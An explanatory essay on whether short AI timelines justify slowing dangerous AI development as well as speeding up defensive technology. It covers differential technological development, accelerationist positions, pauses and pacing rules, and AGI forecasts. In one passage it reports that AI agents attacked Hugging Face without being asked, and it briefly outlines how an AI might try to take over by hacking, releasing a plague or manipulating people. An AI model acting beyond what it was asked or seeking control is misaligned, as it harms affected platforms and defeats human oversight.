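# Do short AI timelines justify slowing dangerous AI development, or only speeding up beneficial tools?

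## The choice between slowing the dangerous and speeding up the protective

Many people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) now expect machines to match skilled humans at most intellectual work within a few years. They disagree about how governments should respond. Some want regulation that slows the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Others think such rules would fail or do more harm than good, and would rather put money and talent into technologies that protect people, such as faster vaccines and more secure software. The disagreement goes back to a principle about the order in which technologies arrive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Several later writers have adopted only part of it.

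### Timelines, general AI and compute

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. A useful timeline gives probabilities for different dates, such as a 20% chance within three years and a 50% chance within eight. A single date doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, and policymakers have to plan for the early dates as well as the middle ones. "Short timelines" are forecasts that put much of the probability in the next few years.

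Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, so forecasters who agree about the technology may still give dates years apart. One might require only competent desk work, while another also requires that the system be able to run a company for a year. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

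The gap between the two could be short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next, more capable AI. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, how this could widen a developer's lead. The ratio between leader and follower stays constant if every developer's AI improves exponentially at the same rate, but it grows if that rate rises as the systems improve. Suppose the leader starts 10 per cent ahead and each developer's growth rate is proportional to its AI's current ability. By the time the follower has improved fivefold, the leader is 83 per cent ahead. Nobody has shown that AI follows this curve, but people worry about small leads because they could grow this way.

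Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, matters here partly because developers have made much of their progress by using more of it. Buterin suggested in the same interview that all of the big jumps in ability up to then came from greater scale. Compute also matters because it comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres, which governments can find and count more easily than ideas or code.

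### The two halves of differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably can't be stopped, because the world has many independent powers and limited ability to monitor them. An imperfectly enforced ban is sometimes good enough, as with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating molecular machines could destroy humanity. He made an exception for technologies that need rare materials or large manufacturing plants, which may matter for AI because its most advanced chips come from very few factories.

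Bostrom argued that people can influence the speed at which each technology develops and therefore, to some extent, the order in which technologies arrive. He called the resulting strategy differential technological development. It aimed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. If a laboratory built a molecular assembler before anyone had a defence against its products, Bostrom wanted states to limit the assembler's use until the defence was in place, to monitor one another, and, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused.

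In his 2002 paper, Bostrom put superintelligence on the list of technologies to hasten, which is at odds with how people now use the principle. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that if it came before advanced nanotechnology, it could help build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. So the principle does not by itself settle whether to hasten or slow AI. That depends on how dangerous the AI is and on whether extra time would make it less so, a possibility to which this part of his argument gave little weight.

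Bostrom returned to the case for delaying dangerous technologies in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The summary *Differential technological development* reprints the main passages. Scientists often object that if a technology is feasible, somebody will build it whatever a cautious government does. Bostrom called this idea the technological completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. He replied that even if this is true, it still matters when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances. He also noticed that researchers who call a funding cut futile almost never say the same of a funding increase, though the argument seems to apply equally to both.

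A harder objection to answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the parts of technology are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would hold back one branch permanently. In the same passage, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes at length, he added that attempts to wall off secret military science succeed only for a while, "perhaps half a decade". That is very little time over a century, but if AGI is five years away, a delay of that length would double the time available. A temporary delay could therefore be worth having even if von Neumann was right about permanent control.

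Doubts like his nevertheless shifted the emphasis toward speeding up protective technologies. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that people might still reduce the danger by "speeding up the development of protective technologies relative to dangerous ones". Slowing the dangerous technologies would also change the relative pace, but Ord's sentence suggests only speeding up the protective ones.

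Anders Sandberg defends that emphasis more fully in *Differential Technology Development*. He starts from the idea that technologies often arrive in an accidental order. Vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and would then have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the New World. If space rockets had come well before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living beyond Earth by the time nuclear war was possible, and the species would have been safer. In each case the same inventions would eventually exist, but people would suffer far less along the way. Early technologies also attract investment, set standards and shape the rules for later ones, so changing the order can have lasting effects.

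According to Sandberg, protective technology can modify a risky technology, as electronic locks do with nuclear weapons. It can also reduce the harm without changing the risky technology, as seat belts do, or replace that technology, as solar power replaces coal. Research on alignment, which aims to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, mostly modifies the risky technology.

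Sandberg favours speeding up protective technology partly because restraint requires every laboratory to hold back, while a vaccine needs only one willing funder. If twenty laboratories could each release something harmful, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. By the same reasoning, having twenty possible funders makes it more likely that at least one will pay for a vaccine. Sandberg also expected new research funding to meet less political resistance than limits on research.

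He did not reject delaying dangerous technologies, and his own conditions for speeding up protective ones fit AI rather badly. He thought protective technology was most promising where it acts directly on the danger and builds on an existing technical core, and least promising for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. His reasoning is clearer for alignment, since disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. But speeding up work on that method does not guarantee that it will arrive first if the development of powerful AI is speeding up too.

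### Three positions on acceleration

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) favours speeding up technology in general, including AI. Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic, set out its principles in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He wrote it under the pen name Beff Jezos, with a co-author who signs as bayeslord. The two compare an economy to an evolving population. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness improves faster when fitness varies more, and infer that free experiment will find useful things sooner than central direction. They also argue that regulators steer a chaotic system using models far too simple for it. Most people in this debate would consider it a plain disaster if machines replaced humans, but these two would not, because they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence.

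In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) makes a more conventional case against slowing AI, based on human welfare. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. He blames excessive precaution for holding back civilian nuclear power, and concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

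That argument is strong wherever people can correct a mistake. Delaying a cure harms people, even if nobody can name them. The argument is weaker for accidents that allow no second attempt. Variation helps a population because the failures die out and the others carry on, so Fisher's theorem is no reassurance about a failure that kills everyone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection, which *Differential technological development* also reprints. He argued that if the world of 1800 had been replaced with that of 1900, the intervening century would have been much more pleasant, but the same events would then have followed a hundred years sooner. On his account, general speed mostly changes when things happen, while the relative speed of different technologies can change how they turn out. The timing still matters a great deal to anyone who would die in the meantime.

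Buterin responded to the manifesto six weeks later with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares much of the accelerationists' impatience. He says even a decade's delay would be incredibly harmful, and he thinks regulators approve drugs and vaccines far too slowly. But he argues that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit alone will not lead to the right one. He proposes d/acc, where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, which means speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack without giving control to a small group.

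Buterin sorted defensive work into four areas. Physical defence covers infrastructure that keeps going when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected. In biology he wanted air filtering, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that people could make locally and take as a nasal spray within a month of an outbreak. Cyber defence includes hardened operating systems and cryptographic proofs that let someone show they are a citizen of a country without showing which citizen. Info-defence, as he called it, deals with cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. His main example is Community Notes, a Twitter system that favours corrections which users from across the political spectrum approve. He linked the four areas with the claim that people can live with less central authority where defence is easy, as the Swiss have done behind their mountains.

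Buterin acknowledged that AI fits this scheme least well. Unlike other inventions, he argued, it is a new type of mind that might overtake humanity, with extinction or an unshakeable dictatorship among the possible results. He preferred to develop tools that keep people involved at each step and, later, brain–computer interfaces. He distrusted plans to put one organisation in charge, and his followers seemed to agree. In all nine small polls, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years for everyone to letting a single organisation have it ten years early. He wondered whether a ban on research into extremely advanced AI might be more popular than licensing. But the essay contained no strategy for bringing about a delay, as he conceded when he answered his critics in *d/acc* (2025).

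In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) praised Buterin's essay for showing what it means to take differential technology development seriously. But he noted that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply, and that Buterin had not specified what change to the market would correct this. Even a policy of only speeding up protective technology, then, probably needs public money or rules. Nielsen was also less pessimistic than Ord about restraint, because societies have given up or restricted asbestos, the pesticide DDT and ozone-destroying chemicals despite the profits in them.

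The remaining position is to do what d/acc recommends and also slow the dangerous part of AI development. This restores both halves of Bostrom's principle and puts AI among the technologies to slow. Buterin's critics in the AI safety community hold this position, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an early version of it, which recommends delaying risky technologies, including advanced AI, while investing in safety research. The paper concedes that the necessary coordination may be hard, but argues that one more year before superintelligence might lower the total risk even if other dangerous technologies kept coming. It adds that a delay of centuries would probably be unwise because those other dangers would accumulate.

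The choice among the three depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, said that at one in a thousand the benefits of speed far outweigh the risk, while at one in two the present course is plainly reckless. He and Buterin both put the probability near 10 per cent, Buterin at 8 or 9, and Wiblin found that range the most awkward because it leaves the balance unclear. Buterin and Verdon were still arguing over whether anyone can or should steer AI progress in April 2026, when Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted their debate, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

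### Slowing, pausing, pacing and banning

Slowing, the broadest of these terms, covers any measure that delays a dangerous capability, including measures that stop nothing outright. For example, in 1996 the United States Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Sandberg recounts that private funders and individual states kept funding the field, so the rule removed a large source of support without ending the research.

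A pause is a temporary halt to the training or use of AI above some level. In 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. Buterin has since described a hardware version, in which governments would build the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment.

Pacing lets development continue at a limited rate so that safety work can keep up. One form is a risk ceiling, which requires a developer to slow down whenever risk would otherwise exceed a set level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several such rules and finds that they can backfire if safety research is unproductive, because a lower monthly risk that lasts for many more months can add up to more danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator that limits how quickly a technology may scale up. In the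 model, a harmful technology can become harmless at a rate that may vary over time but never rises with the scale of use, because harms at large scale are no easier to repair and may be harder. Going slowly therefore gives the regulator time to learn whether the technology is harmful and gives others time to fix it.

A ban forbids a technology or a use of it with no planned end. The United Nations issued the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in 1995, and it came into force in 1998. It outlawed lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in battle. States have largely supported it, though some have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly get around the ban. Sandberg concluded from this and other cases that bans can work when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. The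 most capable AI needs large and visible infrastructure, but many people want it and no single authority decides.

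## The argument from short timelines

Buterin's critics in the AI safety community accepted air filters, vaccines and hardened software, but thought there was too little time to rely on such tools alone. Buterin restated their argument in *d/acc* in January 2025. If strong AI were half a century away, the world could concentrate on building good things. But AGI now looked likely in about three years, with superintelligence perhaps three years after that, so people who wanted to avoid destruction or an irreversible trap would "also have to slow down the bad", through regulation strong enough to upset powerful people. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his 2023 essay.

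He then asked what regulation he would support in the least convenient world, where AI is very dangerous and may be only five years away. He proposed legal liability for harm and, if that was not enough, a temporary worldwide cut in computing power. He regarded both as stopgaps. He reasoned that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so limits on large machines eventually stop working.

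Buterin wanted to use the intervening years for the defensive work he already favoured. An AI trying to take over might hack computers, release an engineered plague or manipulate people, and his programme included a defence against each. He thought even a short delay to finish these defences could be valuable, because a year of work in "wartime mode" might achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

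### Five premises

Set out in full, the critics' argument has five premises:

1. AGI may arrive within years.
2. Rushing to build it is gravely risky.
3. Protection will not be ready in time, even if people speed it up.
4. People would use the time gained well, and it would be worth its cost.
5. Slowing is feasible and does not backfire.

If all five premises are true, governments should both slow the most dangerous AI development and speed up protection. Later sections test them against forecasts, incidents, formal models and history.

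People who reject the conclusion reject different premises. Andreessen disputes the fourth, claiming that delay causes deaths. Someone who wants only to speed up protective tools can accept the first two but think that the tools will arrive in time, or that rules to slow AI would fail.

The argument for slowing works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only about one in three. Even so, a one-in-three chance of preventing a catastrophe could justify a policy that does little harm when it fails. The harm a failed attempt would do therefore matters as much as the chance of success.

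### What short timelines add

Short timelines matter to this argument mainly because they leave less time to build defences. A well-funded protective programme might well finish if AGI were fifty years away, but if AGI were three years away, the same programme could go well and still be incomplete when AGI arrived. A delay of a given length also makes more difference when little time remains.

A hypothetical example illustrates the step from accelerating beneficial tools to also slowing dangerous AI. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI will come in 3 years, a 30 per cent chance that it will come in 7 years, and a 40 per cent chance that it will come in 20 years, and that adequate defences take 8 years to build.

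| Policy | Time to build defences | Possible arrival of AGI | Chance that defences come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 years | 3, 7 or 20 years | 40% |
| Build defences twice as fast | 4 years | 3, 7 or 20 years | 70% |
| Delay AGI by two years | 8 years | 5, 9 or 22 years | 70% |
| Do both | 4 years | 5, 9 or 22 years | 100% |

If AGI would otherwise come in seven years, either delaying it or building defences twice as fast would be enough. If it would come in three, neither would be enough alone. Faster building alone would finish the defences a year late, and delay alone would leave them three years late. Doing both would finish them with a year to spare. The case for doing both therefore depends entirely on the earliest date, three years, because without it, building defences twice as fast would be enough.

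The example leaves out most of what people disagree about. It assumes that the delay has no drawbacks, is certain to work and binds everyone, and that the defences work perfectly from the day they are ready. It also assumes that slowing AI does not slow the defences, although people may need AI to build them. If the two-year delay held up the defences by eighteen months, it would not raise the chance of being ready, which would be 40 per cent with the delay alone and 70 per cent with both measures. A policy of slowing AI therefore has to avoid slowing work on defences.

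### Less time to make the rules

Short timelines also make it harder to slow AI by law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes political institutions as very slow. He writes that in only four years, AI went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. A law that took two years to pass and another year to come into force would take effect just as a three-year forecast came due.

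Haste makes mistakes more likely, and a short timeline leaves less time to correct them. Buterin gave the example of California's SB 1047, the main proposal for regulating AI in 2024, which would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model of leading quality for about $6 million, and developers of other new models were shifting their spending from training models to running them. Buterin concluded that the bill's drafters had tied it too closely to the technology of the time. Lawmakers could revise such a threshold several times over decades, but if they have only three years, the first version may still be in force when it matters most.

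Buterin also expected governments to exempt their own militaries, which he considered the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. A law with that exemption could burden ordinary developers while leaving the greatest danger unrestricted. It could also delay vaccine design or software repair in the years when people most needed them.

Governments that wait until they can write a better rule may lose the ability to enforce one. *The Closing Window* lists several ways this could happen, including the spread of suitable hardware, continued improvement in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, no government can recall every copy. Lawmakers facing a short timeline could reduce both the risk of a poorly designed rule and the risk of acting too late by passing a simple law early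 and letting an agency adjust its thresholds as the technology changes.

### Why slowing deserves a serious attempt

Many people who feared extinction from AI used to dismiss the idea of slowing its development. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, accused them of a double standard. Some had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, yet considered it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people. Grace argued only that coordination was not obviously harder than the technical problem, which the same people had taken on enthusiastically.

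She also argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Useful ideas can also go undeveloped when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. Grace inferred that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Penicillin is poor evidence about AI, though, since neglecting an obscure discovery is much easier than restraining an industry that investors and governments are competing to lead.

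Grace argued more generally that people treat limited effects as if they were zero, assuming that a delay is worthless unless it lasts forever, or that a rule is worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. She replied that even a couple of years could matter a great deal. Each extra year gives the world eight billion more person-years, and safety work needs only a tiny share of them. Relations between countries can improve in that time, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did about Covid in February 2020. A one-year delay might therefore give people a decent chance of securing more time.

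Grace was not worried that ignorant regulators would choose the wrong rules. She noted that badly designed rules slow down whole areas of activity every day, usually by accident. This is a good answer if the aim is simply to slow AI down, but it is less convincing if the aim is to slow dangerous AI while speeding up protection, because a clumsy rule may slow both. Grace conceded that speeding up a particular thing might require understanding it. She tentatively favoured slowing AI, but mainly wanted people to think about it before ruling it out.

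Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treated the ability to slow down as part of one of three abilities that safe development requires. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it. Each depends on the others. For example, an evaluator who finds a serious danger can do little about it unless somebody can halt the work, and a halt achieves little unless researchers use it to make the next system safer.

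Carlsmith thought that opponents of restraint often failed to address the basic argument for it. Safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it, and in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if developers slow down enough to finish it. Anyone who accepts this and still opposes restraint has a plan under which humanity dies in those scenarios. An opponent can reply that restraint might cause a disaster in other scenarios, for instance by helping a dictatorship take the lead. Carlsmith accepted that people have to weigh the two sets of scenarios against each other.

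He also estimated how much a year of delay must lower the risk of an AI catastrophe to be worthwhile. The estimate assumes that safe superintelligence would end both ordinary death and every other threat to civilisation, which makes the case against waiting as strong as possible. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1 per cent a year. On these figures, the required reduction is somewhere between 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive now.

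So a high risk justifies waiting only if the risk falls during the wait. It will probably fall fastest at first, while researchers are solving the easier problems. In another invented example, the first year of delay cuts the risk by 4 percentage points, and each later year cuts it by half as much as the year before. Someone who required a cut of at least 0.75 points a year would stop waiting after three years, and someone who required at least 0.1 would stop after six. Carlsmith thought delays of at least a few years would easily pass such a test, but he was much less sure about decades. He criticised advocates who would keep restrictions in place until there was a formal proof of safety, because the other dangers continue in the meantime.

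He also leaned towards a few years because of practical limits. He cited a 2024 estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Catching up could take less time if AI speeds up research on algorithms, or more if a pause leaves researchers with too little compute for experiments.

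Carlsmith also listed ways restraint could do harm. It could concentrate AI development in a single powerful project, give authoritarian governments time to catch up, or create a compute overhang, a stock of unused chips and methods that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. He still wanted governments to build the capacity for restraint so they could use it if the evidence of danger grew stronger. But he rejected the view that safety advocates should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

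### Whether to slow early or late

If people can slow AI for only a year or two, they have to decide when a slowdown would help most. Grace described an argument for waiting, though she did not endorse it. Safety research may work better on more advanced systems, so a developer with a lead over its rivals might save its slowdown for the last stage before real danger. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". For example, a company nine months ahead could spend up to nine months on safety without falling behind.

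*RSPs are pauses done right* defends a rule that also postpones a slowdown until danger is near. Under a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company commits to stop at a certain level of AI ability unless it has met specified safety conditions. The restriction applies only to models with abilities relevant to serious harm, so its supporters can say exactly what they want to prevent.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pauses do not maximise the time spent at the critical levels of AI ability, because a pause holds AI at one level and society may need time to adapt at several. It instead proposes adjustable limits on the compute that developers use for AI research, and a tax on deploying models above certain levels of ability.

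Estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggest that a short wait repeated with every new model can delay AI progress more than a longer interruption to a single training run. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Eli Lifland, 2026) considers a six-week delay to one pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model. In the group's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, although Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher. He compared this with a rule that developers wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research. If developers followed the rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These figures are medians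 from very uncertain forecasts.

Slowing late works only if someone recognises the right moment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He said slowing to 50 would not be enough and the driver had to stop. He thought the 14-day wait, which Anthropic had just adopted as an experiment, was more like slowing to 85.

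His comparison fits if nobody can see any distance ahead. But if evaluators can detect danger a little before it arrives, a lower speed gives more time to brake, which is why drivers slow down in ordinary fog. The case for slowing late therefore depends heavily on what Carlsmith calls risk evaluation.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so using up that lead, whether early or late, would not be enough.

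These recommendations rest on different assumptions about how much delay is possible. A company that can pause for only one year and has no hope of an agreement has good reason to wait until its models are close to dangerous. A government that could turn an early pause into a treaty might gain many more years of delay than it used up. Carlsmith gives another reason to start early if a long pause is coming anyway. More advanced AI may make biological weapons easier to build, so a later pause would take place in a more dangerous world.

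### What people would do with the extra time

The usual objection to the fourth premise is that nobody would know what to do during a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that this objection was good in 2023 but no longer is. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that current models could teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong and how to prevent it, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

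Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the pace of AI development. Progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei proposed a three-step plan for pacing the most capable models, but in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", while saying that developers needed to slow down for the "most treacherous stretch" of the journey.

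He was probably right about alignment experiments in 2023. Suppose a six-month pause that year had delayed every later model by six months. The models worth studying and the critically dangerous ones would both have arrived later, so the interval between them, when experiments are most useful, would have stayed the same. If chips had piled up during the pause and let developers catch up quickly afterwards, that interval might even have shrunk.

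But legislators could have used the time to draft laws, and engineers could have worked on vaccines or repaired insecure software, without waiting for a more capable model. In December 2022, Grace had listed changes in policy, diplomacy and public opinion among the benefits of delay. The first step of Amodei's own plan is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and companies could have begun working out how to do that in 2023. He also says that slowing gives society more time for public debate. So his objection to a 2023 pause holds for research that needed better models, but much less for preparation in general. Still, nobody can show that governments would have used six months well.

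His claim about 2026 has better support, because researchers can now study harmful behaviour in systems that act on their own. It is less clear that a year or two would be enough. Lifland and his colleagues do not think researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping on safety. Amodei's comparison with bacteria may also apply again, because some of what researchers learn now may not carry over if superintelligence turns out to be as different from today's models as today's models are from those of 2023.

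A developer waiting for more informative models could also keep putting off a slowdown, because each year's models will probably be better subjects for research than the last. Amodei did eventually decide that it was time to slow down. A policy based on his reasoning would need to specify in advance what evidence should trigger a slowdown.

How much time people need depends on the work they plan to do. Carlsmith favours using AI for much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Even a few years could then be valuable, but the rules would have to let researchers keep using capable models and large amounts of compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate an international ban, would rather use the time to make humans intelligent enough to solve the problem themselves. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological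 brains. Copying the working structure of a human brain into a computer might eventually be faster, but he cited an estimate that fewer than 500 people were working on it directly. A one-year delay would do very little for either plan.

A limit on AI development would also make AI safer only if companies used the time to study and fix their models, and regulators would need people inside the companies to check that they did. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that kept every company in its current place would suit the leader, whatever its motives.

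## Forecasts and measurements of how soon general AI will arrive

The argument for slowing AI starts from the premise that AGI may arrive within years. This premise holds even if AGI is unlikely by 2030, as long as the chance is large enough that a government should plan for it. Surveys of experts mostly give dates in the 2040s or later, but tests of current models show faster progress than most of those experts expected.

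### What forecasters expect

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked some of them about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about full automation of labour, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. The first date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

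Despite such distant dates, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more precisely, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, an even chance that it would happen by 2050. For superforecasters, who have unusually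 good records at predicting world events, the corresponding year was 2047. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

The essayist Scott Alexander gave much earlier dates in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks current models are already intelligent enough for most of this work, but that they get confused, invent facts and have a poor grasp of their situation. He expects these faults to shrink about as fast as the more measurable ones. His later dates allow for a shortage of computing power around 2028, or for some limitation that the present faults conceal.

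The AI Futures Project has the shortest timelines. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, imagined AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning roughly that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027. The second is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

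| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals at most desk work | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065, if it happens before 2100 |
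| Astral Codex Ten, June 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues use a stricter definition than Alexander or the institute, yet give the earliest dates. The forecasters probably disagree more about how much AI will speed up AI research, which Alexander calls one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking.

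### How earlier forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they predict something in six months, people should expect it in six to 18.

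Todd had made the same mistake. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. A December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers was much further off. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

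*AI 2027* has been among the most accurate forecasts, although it predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. By August the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Revenue had grown faster than in the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion a year.

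This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI test scores will rise slowly. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of slow economic change, since most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so someone who was wrong by thirty years about a famous theorem may be much closer about when AI can run a business.

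### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

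In the usual form of this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve falls gently, so the horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80 per cent horizon was about 70 minutes.

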